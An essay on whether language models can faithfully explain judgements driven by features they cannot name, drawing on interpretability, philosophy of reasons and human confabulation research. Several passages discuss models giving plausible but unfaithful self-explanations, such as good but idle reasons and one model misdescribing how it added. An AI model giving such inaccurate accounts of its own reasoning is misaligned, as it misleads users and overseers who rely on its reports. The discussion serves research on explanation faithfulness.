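# Whether a model can faithfully explain a judgement made with features it cannot put into words

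## What a faithful explanation is, and three ways a feature can be out of reach of language

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model produced it. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes the process that produced the output. Researchers look for such explanations for image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Language models can also explain their own outputs.

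Suppose a language model that moderates comments on a website labels a user's comment abusive, and the user asks why. The label is a judgement, meaning an output that classifies, rates, chooses or answers, and for which someone can ask a reason. If the model then outputs "This comment insults another user", that sentence may describe the comment correctly but be wrong about why the model applied the label. The label may have come from a pattern in the text that has little to do with insults, and English may have no word for that pattern. Whether any sentence could then correctly describe where the label came from depends on how the model works internally and on how strict a standard the sentence has to meet.

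### From a comment to a label

A language model cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things. Its attention component brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that in "you are an idiot" the numbers at "idiot" come to depend on the "you" three words before. Its other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the numbers already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as

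$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the numbers that enter layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ the numbers after attention adds its output, and $h_\ell$ the numbers that leave the layer. The formula omits a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and in this case "abusive" gets the highest.

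An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. It typically has thousands of entries, none of them labelled.

A feature is a pattern, in the input or in the activations, that the model distinguishes and can use, whether or not the pattern has a name. Researchers often picture a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. To measure a feature's strength, one multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. For a toy activation of (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength is 0.54 + 0 + 0.32 = 0.86. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If an activation lies far along it, the model represents the input at that layer as strongly involving fur. The paper also cautions that this strength is not always a measure of how much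 fur the input contains.

Papers use the word "feature" differently. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a specific and often highly non-linear pattern in the input that some layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four other uses: a single neuron, a direction, an element of the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts), and a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that drives some behaviour). Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for the representation of a concept that people can interpret. That would rule out nameless features by definition, and it fits awkwardly with their own account of a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description".

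Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its outputs, and nothing in it pushes features to line up with words. A direction that helps with prediction can persist whether it tracks insults or some blend of punctuation, sentence length and topic that no human moderator would think of. Single neurons are often hard to label also because many respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models encode more features than an activation has entries, so features must share entries. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes from the literature that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

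### Explanations from outside, and explanations from the model

The website could explain the label without prompting the model for an explanation. A program might delete each word of the comment in turn and record how far the probability of "abusive" drops. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the result a highlight explanation. It is a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each word, which a screen can show as shades of colour. Some other methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour near a single input, and SHAP averages a word's contribution over many combinations of words.

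These methods have a concrete link to the model, but they can explain a judgement only by pointing to parts of the input. A highlight on "idiot" doesn't show whether the model treated the word as an insult, as a rare word, or as a word that often comes at the end of short, angry comments.

A self-explanation is a model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an output. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that this is a recent development, because in earlier work a separate model or algorithm usually produced the explanation. The advantage of a self-explanation over a highlight is that it can use any word in the language. Its weakness is that the model writes "This comment insults another user" the same way it writes any other text, one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Sarkar (2024), in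 *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls this "simply another execution of the language model" and proposes the name "exoplanation" for the result, because it stands outside the output it purports to explain. Sarkar argues that asking for the label and the explanation in a single prompt does not help, because the explanation is still predicted text, even if the request changes the label.

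Sarkar's title claims more than the argument supports. The argument is that an explanation cannot reflect information about how the model reached the label if the model cannot access that information while writing the explanation. Whether the model has that access is an empirical question that depends on the model. Madsen and colleagues observe that the same weights produce both the label and the explanation, so the model could in principle access or simulate its own classification behaviour. A transformer that writes its explanation directly below the comment can also use attention to draw on activations from the comment's positions. But training on next-token prediction does not guarantee that the model has learned to use these activations to explain its label.

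Madsen and colleagues suggest that a model imitating people closely enough, both in labelling comments and in giving reasons, might produce explanations that match its behaviour without drawing on its own workings.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

People who read an explanation mostly react to how sensible it sounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to sound like those people, but nothing in that training makes its explanations reflect the reasoning of the model that made the judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a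 defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Usefulness is no proof of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was false about the model. For similar reasons they rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, since a person able to judge whether the explanation was true of the model would have had no need of it. (This supposes that nobody knows the model's rule from some other source, which is the normal situation with a deployed system.)

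What the "true reasoning process" of a network is turns out to be hard to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only tests that rest on three unstated assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

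Each assumption gives critics a way to refute an explanation method. For example, the assumption about matching predictions implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that agree on every comment. But that assumption is doubtful as stated, since one model could look up insults in a list while another computed the same labels differently. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumptions as ones the field relies on in practice, and they decline to endorse the one about independent contributions.

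Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some box must hold at least two), the explanation and the process will diverge on some inputs. Critics will therefore always be able to find a counterexample, and calling every method "unfaithful" doesn't help anyone choose among them. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but not for question answering. It might also be reliable only in one region of the input space, or for a single input. For example, it could explain a particular comment well even if it fails on sarcasm.

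However, the existing scales for grading faithfulness conflict, so calling one explanation "more faithful" than another means little without naming the scale. Two common scales for highlights are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction weakens when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up on the highlighted words alone. If a comment contains two insults, either of which would be enough for the label, highlighting one of them scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other insult still triggers the label. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a third scale and proves that any two of the three can conflict, by constructing two explanations of the same output that they rank in opposite orders.

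Lost information also does not always lead to divergence, because an explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. "The comment insults another user" may be true of what produced the label even if the comment's length and the hour of posting also played a part. Completeness, meaning how much of what influenced the judgement an explanation covers, is a separate property. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) measures an explanation's fidelity twice, once for soundness and once for completeness. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), summarising earlier work, describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

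*Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that one can always explain a network perfectly by disclosing all its operations and parameters, but no one could understand such an explanation, so any readable one has to leave things out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that this applies to language models because their computation is spread across the whole network, and converting it into a step-by-step narrative necessarily drops material. They object to calling an explanation unfaithful merely because it omits one factor.

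Some omissions are harmless, but that depends on what the reader will take the explanation to imply. If the hour of posting decided the label and the insult barely counted, then "because it insults another user" gives the wrong reason, and a reader who relied on it would mispredict the next label. This failure would lower the explanation's simulatability, which is the degree to which it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. An explanation can therefore misrepresent the reasons for a judgement by leaving something out as well as by saying something false.

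### Three obstacles between a feature and a sentence

A feature is linguistically accessible when the model can report it in words that its reader understands. Three different obstacles can prevent this.

The feature may correspond to a familiar concept that never appears in the model's report. For instance, the moderation model might flag comments partly because of spellings typical of one dialect, while its self-explanation mentions only rudeness. English has the word "dialect", and the model can use it in other contexts, but the feature that drives the label has no working connection to the process that writes the explanation.

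A description may also exist but be too long or too precise to state. The label might depend on a weighted sum over four thousand pairs of words, with every weight mattering to the third decimal place. Each item is ordinary, but the whole description would fill a book. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the similar example of a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one's table, which would be so specific that people wouldn't use it often enough for it to stay in the language.

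Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit of this sort for models as wholes. In simplified notation, and ignoring small terms, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \text{perplexity}] + \text{length of explanation} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)]$$

Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the right output better. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output $Y$ from the input $X$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the cases the model is given. When the task is complex, the right-hand side is large, so either the model predicts badly or the explanation is long. The theorem applies to explanations from which one could compute the model's output probabilities for any input, to any precision. It therefore rules out a short, complete explanation of a good moderation model, but not a short, true explanation of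 why one comment got a particular label.

The remaining obstacle is that no human concept matches the feature. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled experts, and it may have rested on a general pattern in the board position that no human player had thought of, though a surprising move is only indirect evidence of an unknown concept. They also expect mismatches where the vocabulary looks adequate. A feature that responds to most of what people call insults will probably respond to some other things too, so the label "insult" fits it only roughly.

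An overlong description and a missing concept are not sharply distinct. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, if at great length, and on that view a missing concept is a very long description that nobody has written yet. There is still a practical difference. A patient reader could work through the four thousand word pairs and apply them to a new comment, but a Go player who studied a list of every board position in which AlphaGo's pattern had occurred might be no better at recognising the next one.

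Whether a self-explanation can be faithful may therefore depend on the case. Where a familiar concept is missing from the report, a short true sentence exists, and better training or a tool that reads the activations might supply it. Where the full description is too long, a short sentence can be true only if it is incomplete, and what it leaves out matters a great deal. Where no concept matches the feature, it is open to dispute whether any sentence in the existing language would be true or whether people must first learn a new word. The evidence is unlikely to cover the three cases evenly, because experimenters need a description of the feature to check a self-explanation against, and a description is easiest to get when the feature already has a name.

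## The reasons a model asserts and the reasons that explain its judgement

The sentence "This comment insults another user" can answer whether the comment deserves the label "abusive" or how the model came to apply that label. Philosophers draw similar distinctions for human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours an act, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour the act and acts on. An explanatory reason explains why the agent acted, even if it does not favour the act or the agent did not have it in mind.

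Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be what motivated the government. But some members may have backed the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The benefit to children is still a normative reason for the tax, even though it didn't motivate those members.

Motivating and explanatory reasons can also differ. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, so there is no normative reason for it. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, because he acts in light of it. But the infidelity can't explain the killing, because it never happened, and most philosophers hold that only something true can explain anything. The fact that Othello believes she was unfaithful explains the killing instead.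 The two kinds of reason can differ even when the agent has made no mistake. If John punches Peter after finding out that Peter betrayed him, John's motivating reason is the betrayal, while the fact that John knows about it is an explanatory reason.

Some explanations of an act don't cite the agent's reasons. Jess may go to the hospital because her father is in intensive care, which is her reason for going. "She always goes on Tuesdays" also explains the visit, but as a habit, without giving her reason. Similarly, "the developers trained the model on comments that moderators had removed" helps explain why the model labelled a comment "abusive", but it gives no ground for the label.

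### What a model's "because" claims

An asserted reason is a consideration that an explanation gives as the ground for a judgement. When people explain their own acts, they normally present the asserted reason as their motivating reason, the one they acted on. A model's explanation of its own judgement has the same form. "I labelled it abusive because it insults another user" reads as a report of what the model based the label on. The asserted reason may also be a good normative reason, since an insult is a fair ground for the label. But if the insult played no part in producing the label, the asserted reason does not explain the judgement.

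Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, deliberately built a system of the last sort. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, and turned the remarks into a grammar for generating similar sentences. They trained a network to translate a game situation and a move into the sentence a person might have given for it. The network produced the expected kind of sentence in 69 to 80 per cent of test cases, depending on the map. This score measures agreement with human-style commentary on the move. Ehsan and colleagues state that the sentences need not reflect how the game-playing agent chose its move.

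A reason that a model asserts for a judgement, such as the moderation label, can be a good or bad justification for it. The reason can also be operative, meaning that it helped to produce the label, or idle, meaning that it did not. For example, a website might give the model the comment "You're an idiot" along with the time it was posted, three in the morning, and the age of the account.

| Asserted reason | As a ground for the label | What changing the input shows | Combination |
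|---|---|---|---|
| "It insults another user" | Good | The label disappears when "teacher" replaces "idiot" | Good and operative |
| "It insults another user" | Good | The label survives that change, and disappears only when the time of posting moves to noon | Good and idle |
| "It was posted at 3 a.m." | Bad | The label disappears when the time of posting moves to noon | Bad and operative |
| "The account is new" | Bad | The label stays whatever the age of the account | Bad and idle |

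Faithfulness depends on whether the reason was operative, and plausibility depends mostly on whether it is good. "It was posted at 3 a.m." would be a faithful explanation that any human moderator would reject, and an engineer trying to repair the model would be glad to have it. A good but idle reason is the hardest to catch, because a reader who checks the explanation against the comment will find an insult there. (Changing one thing at a time can miss an operative reason if the insult and the hour would each have been enough for the label.)

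A model will find it hard to state a bad but operative reason when the feature behind it has no name. If a label came from a nameless blend of punctuation, length and topic, the model has no short sentence to describe that blend. It can only assert reasons that have names, and the ones people give when they write about abusive comments are mostly good. So I expect nameless features to make models more likely to explain their judgements with good but idle reasons, which would support the label but didn't produce it.

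A model can make a mistake like Othello's when it mislabels a comment. Suppose it labels "He called me an idiot" abusive and explains that the comment insults another user. Strictly speaking, that explanation is wrong, because the comment only reports an insult. But it could still be informative about the model, if the activations registered an insult and this produced the label. A test of faithfulness should therefore not mark down an explanation just because it is false of the comment.

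### Whether a network has reasons of its own

A network may not have anything like motivating reasons. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She asks whether the score was due to her income, her late card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each item sits in the input and the millions of operations that follow, but it insists that no particular point in the network means anything by itself. If the bank is right, it is unclear what "because of your late payments" could describe in the network.

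Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, answer with what they call a functional picture, on which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of them. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert puts an applicant, April, among his top three, but the hiring system leaves her out. Without knowing the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell whether he or the system is right. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

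According to Baum and colleagues, a proper reason explanation gives information that contributed to the recommendation and contains no confabulations. It may leave out all but the most relevant considerations, as human explanations do, but it should make clear what role each one it includes played. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against April or merely stopped giving her credit for the degree, and he may agree with one but not the other.

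Baum and colleagues see several obstacles to getting such explanations from a neural network. It may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or the process may be spread across the network where people can't get at it. The reasons may also be too complicated to grasp, or belong to a conceptual scheme that human terms can't express, though the paper notes philosophical doubts about whether such a scheme makes sense. They propose to approximate the network with a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants, and to take the reasons from that system. This fits poorly with their ban on confabulation, since two systems can make the same recommendations for different reasons.

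Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation can suffice for judging whether a decision is justified even if it misdescribes the network's internal states, provided that it reliably tracks what the network does. He cites a risk tool that uses 137 variables but whose results could be predicted from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. His account borrows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, the "beliefs" would include generalisations it learned in training, such as "if the offence is more serious than 8 out of 10 and the offender is over 21, then high risk". Anyone who knows this rule can work out that it does not make an 18-year-old with a category 7 offence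 high risk. If the rules counted a prisoner's Hispanic heritage against him, he would know enough to challenge his score.

Zerilli's standard is simulatability: the reason a model gives is good enough if it helps people predict the model's outputs. However, he means explanations that someone derives from a system's behaviour. A language model's self-explanation is one more output, and nobody has fitted it to the model's other labels. It would have to be shown to help people predict the model's outputs before Zerilli's view could support it.

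Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that both defences fail, and considers two families of views about reason explanations. On causal or dispositional views, having a motivating reason involves taking something to favour the act, and it is unclear how a black-box model's states could ground that attitude. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. The explainer must be able to answer further "why" questions accurately, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions. He recommends causal explanations instead, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on the systems too much. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*,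 by contrast, proposes a shift from causal explanation to explanation by reasons.

If Graff is right, "because it insults another user" can be at most a causal claim, for example that the insult raised the probability of the label. I think such an explanation can still be faithful, because the difference between operative and idle reasons is itself causal and doesn't require the model to approve of anything. A chatbot does complicate Graff's second argument, since it will answer any number of follow-up questions about why insults are objectionable. But those answers also have to be accurate about the label, which fluency doesn't guarantee.

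A more radical proposal is to stop asking for motivating reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that explanations are supposed to give such reasons but that current methods can't. For instance, the simple model that LIME fits to one person's case would be wrong for someone else's. They would ask for normative reasons instead. A man who donates blood only to find out whether he has a contagious disease has a reason that explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out what actually moved her. Babic and colleagues want the same for Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think he should get a moral case for his position, based on considerations such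 as medical need, likely benefit and fair treatment.

Under this proposal, "because it insults another user" defends the label and makes no claim about where it came from, so a good reason would pass even if it played no part in the model's judgement. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the reason that did produce the label will affect later judgements. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeals judge. A model that labels comments by the hour of posting raises a similar worry. If it correctly labels "You're an idiot", posted at 3 a.m., it will also give that label to a polite comment posted at the same hour.

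Babic and colleagues can reply that justification also covers the pattern of outcomes. In one of their examples, 50 older White patients in poor health occupy the first 50 places in the kidney queue, ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. An observer can see that something may be wrong without inspecting the model. But this check works only if someone knows which groups to compare. If the feature the model relies on has no name, the people it disadvantages may not form a group that anyone would think to compare.

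The broader debate over whether high-stakes systems need explanations continues. Buijsman (2026) defends the requirement in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Taylor points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the motives for wanting explanations often call for ones that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

### People whose stated reasons did not produce their choices

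Zerilli argues partly that models should be held to the same standard as people, whose reasons for a decision others accept without scanning their brains. But psychologists have found that those reasons can be badly wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment they had disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was best and why. The pairs were identical, but about 40 per cent chose the rightmost pair and about 12 per cent the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

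Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people may instead rely on the context and on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. The shoppers in their study seem to have been sincere, so their explanations are a standard case of confabulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to defend the shoppers' explanations. A bias towards the right may explain why the last pair seemed better, and the shopper may then have chosen it because it seemed better. The reason she gave would be her motivating reason, and the bias would be an explanatory reason behind it. The same could happen in a network. Spellings typical of a dialect might strengthen the feature that registers insults, which then produces the label "abusive". The explanation "because it insults another user" would correctly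 describe the last step but omit the effect of the spellings, which a dialect speaker would want to know about.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller challenged Nisbett and Wilson's evidence in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They objected, as Šekrst and Geld summarise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person could access. In the stocking experiment, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair if position had no effect. About 21 chose the rightmost, so position may have changed the choices of as few as eight people. The experiment can't identify who was influenced, so any particular shopper who denied the influence might have been right.

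Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem by recording what each person chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and then asked for reasons. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials, or about 26 per cent including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some participants gave reasons that fit only the face they had rejected, such as earrings that the woman they had chosen was not wearing.

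In 2006, Johansson and colleagues went on to compare the wording of people's explanations for real choices and for swapped ones. According to Šekrst and Geld, they found relatively few systematic differences. The wording of an explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is false.

The swap gives people misleading evidence about their own choice, so the results don't show that explanations are equally unreliable without it. Šekrst and Geld also describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues investigated choice blindness using a brain-computer interface. Participants' reports reflected both internal evidence about the decision and the feedback they received, and misleading feedback influenced the reports more when the internal evidence was weak. So people seem to partly access the decision and partly reconstruct it.

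Arthur Reber's work on artificial grammars, which began in the 1960s, appears to show people making judgements with features they can't put into words. Participants memorised strings of the letters P, S, T, V and X, without knowing that the strings followed a grammar, a set of rules for which letters could come next at each point. Reber then told them that there were rules and asked which new strings followed them. In such experiments people typically get 60 to 80 per cent right, where guessing would give 50, but they can't state the grammar.

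People who have learned to judge strings from an artificial grammar can state part of what they know. Mathews and colleagues (1989) had participants stop at intervals and give instructions to an unseen partner. Partners who relied on the instructions did better than chance, but worse than the participants who gave them. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) asked participants to mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable, and found that these marks could account for how well they did. This suggests that participants may have worked largely from fragments they could point to, such as common pairs of letters, and may never have learned the full grammar. If so, it would be unfair to call their statements incomplete for leaving out rules they never used.

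Reber's participants failed to describe the grammar in English, although the experimenters could. His experiments are therefore better evidence about knowledge that a person fails to report than about concepts that no one could express.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a distinction that helps reconcile these findings. As Šekrst and Geld explain it, people can report what they were attending to during a task more reliably than they can explain why they reached a decision, because explaining requires further inference. A later review of 94 studies found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but that asking them to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance.

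### What carries over to models

What transfers most safely is the weak claim that a coherent explanation is not evidence of its own accuracy. Checking one takes some independent record of the judgement or its causes, which is why Johansson's team had to keep track of the photographs. (Šekrst and Geld press this point against systems that translate activations into text, which they think repeat the human problem.)

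Smith and Miller's objection is easier to meet for models than for people. An experimenter can change one word in a comment, run it through the model again, and compare the two probabilities of "abusive". But a shopper asked to choose again, with the stockings in a different order, would remember the first choice.

People and models may confabulate for different reasons. If the shoppers relied on common beliefs about how people choose stockings, those beliefs were at least about human minds. A language model has learned the same beliefs from text and may apply them to a process that works quite differently. One model, for example, described the addition method taught in schools when it had computed the sum another way. Models could therefore explain themselves less faithfully than people do. But a model's activations from the comment remain available as it writes, whereas a shopper's memory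 of the choice fades, so the human results don't set an upper limit on how faithful a model's explanations could become.

People also often adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* uses this to reject the claim that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. A human moderator who tells her colleagues that she removes insults has a reason to remove the next one, even if insults had little to do with her first decision. If she does, her statement becomes more accurate. A language model's explanation may influence its later labels while the text remains in the conversation, but it does not carry over to a new conversation unless the developers store it or train the model to act on it.

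## Arguments about whether words can be true of a feature that has no name

Consider a moderation model simple enough to write down in one line. It gives each comment a score,

$$s = 0.2n + 0.8u$$

and flags the comment as abusive when $s$ exceeds 0.5. The variable $n$ is 1 if the comment contains an insult and 0 if it doesn't. The variable $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of a feature that has no name.

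Suppose two comments each contain an insult. In the strong comment, $u$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.92. Removing the insult lowers the score to 0.72, so the model still flags the comment. In the borderline comment, $u$ is 0.4 and the score is 0.52. Removing the insult lowers the score to 0.32, so the model no longer flags it.

This assumes that removing the insult does not affect $u$, which may not be true in a real network. If deleting the word also lowered $u$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the strong comment's score would fall to 0.48 and its flag would disappear too. An experimenter who could edit only the text would attribute the drop to the insult, although more than half of it would have come through the unnamed feature.

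### Four explanations of the same flag

The table compares four explanations the model might give in a case where sarcasm often accompanies a high $u$ but affects neither $u$ nor the score.

| Explanation | Strong comment | Borderline comment | Completeness | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of the insult" | False: the flag survives without the insult | True: the flag goes without it | Omits $u$ | Poor guide to other comments |
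| "The insult, and mostly something I cannot name" | True | True on one reading of "mostly" | Mentions both factors but describes only one | A warning, with no predictions |
| "The insult, and the feature at these coordinates" | True | True | Complete once it includes the values, weights and threshold | High for someone who can read activations |
| "The insult, and the sarcastic tone" | False: removing the sarcasm changes nothing | False for the same reason | Puts something else in place of $u$ | Good predictions until sarcasm and $u$ come apart |

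Whether "because of the insult" is true depends on what "because" means. The insult added 0.2 to the strong comment's score, so the explanation is true if it means only that the insult raised the score. But the person who wrote the comment will probably take it to mean, falsely, that the comment would have been fine without the insult.

The explanation can mislead even for the borderline comment. An insult alone scores only 0.2. The model flags a comment with an insult when $u$ is above 0.375 and a comment without one when $u$ is above 0.625, so the insult changes the result only when $u$ is between those values. If $u$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens for a quarter of all comments. Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete explanations (also discussed in the debate over tests that plant hints) would therefore help with the borderline comment but not with the strong one.

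The explanation "Mostly something I cannot name" is correct about how much each factor added to the score. The unnamed feature supplied 78 per cent of the strong comment's score and 62 per cent of the borderline comment's. But the borderline comment needed both factors to reach the threshold, so neither mattered more than the other to whether it was flagged. The explanation is also uninformative, since it would be true of almost any large model. Both writers would get the same explanation, although only the writer of the borderline comment could have avoided the flag by leaving out the insult.

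A pointer does better because it identifies the feature. Given the coordinates, an engineer can set $u$ to zero and confirm that both flags disappear. A pointer can also be a set of examples, such as twenty comments in which $u$ is high. Examples are easier for an ordinary reader to use, but any twenty comments have many things in common, so the reader may notice a shared topic when the model is responding to something else.

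The sarcasm explanation would probably satisfy the most readers, because it uses familiar words and seems complete. If sarcasm accompanies a high $u$ in nine comments out of ten, the explanation will also help people predict flags, and it might meet Zerilli's standard of reliable tracking. But removing the sarcasm from a comment without changing $u$ would not remove the flag.

### Pointing to a feature and saying what it means

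In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate designating a representation from interpreting it. Designating a representation means specifying which one is under study, by an identifier, coordinates or a procedure that reliably finds it. Interpreting it means expressing in human concepts the distinction it encodes. The paper calls a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model represents and uses it but humans have no adequate concept for it. Researchers might be able to locate such a representation, change it and measure the effects without being able to interpret it.

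In the toy model, the coordinates identify $u$ without describing what it represents, which is enough for a true explanation. A detective can correctly say that whoever left the footprints broke the window without knowing who that was, and further evidence could prove the claim wrong. Similarly, "The feature at these coordinates produced most of the score" can be true or false even if nobody knows what the feature represents. It is less clear whether this puts the feature into words, because a reader who knows only the coordinates can't tell which comments have the feature.

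Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation. Researchers can repeatedly find the same internal structure across a defined set of contexts, changing it has reliable effects, and attempts to describe its meaning give weak or unstable results. The second sign matters because a feature can correlate with something interpretable and still have little effect on what the model computes. The effect may also be unfamiliar, such as making it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

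One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might label this feature "expectation violation", but the model could be tracking something more specific. The label would then fit these examples and fail on others, which is the same defect "sarcastic tone" has, though harder to detect here.

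Pierucci and colleagues also argue that existing research may give a misleading picture of how familiar the inside of a model is. Researchers often start from a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for activations that match it. Finding many matches this way doesn't show that little else is there. (Experiments on image classifiers and game engines give more direct evidence that models use features people can't name.)

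According to the paper, a model might describe which inputs activate a representation, which other representations are close to it and what changing it does, and still not have translated it. One could object that a full account of these relations is the interpretation, with nothing left to translate. A practical test makes this dispute easier to settle. If people who study the account can predict which new comments will have a high $u$, they understand the feature well enough to explain flags, even if they have no word for it.

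### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that finite descriptions can't cover every property of a network's internal state. They define a property broadly, as any set of possible states, and a state has the property if it belongs to the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can put all such strings in a single numbered list, shortest first.

If there are infinitely many possible states, the list of descriptions must miss some properties. Cantor's theorem implies this, and the idea behind the proof is short. Pick out a numbered sequence of states to go with the numbered descriptions. Now define a property that the first state has exactly when the first description is not true of it, that the second state has exactly when the second description is not true of it, and so on. This property differs from each described property on at least one state,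 so no description on the list denotes it. (The definition just given isn't a counterexample, because it relies on knowing what every description in the language denotes, which no description in that language can express.)

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. If there are $N$ states, there are $2^N$ properties, and one could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. The obstacle is then the length of the description.

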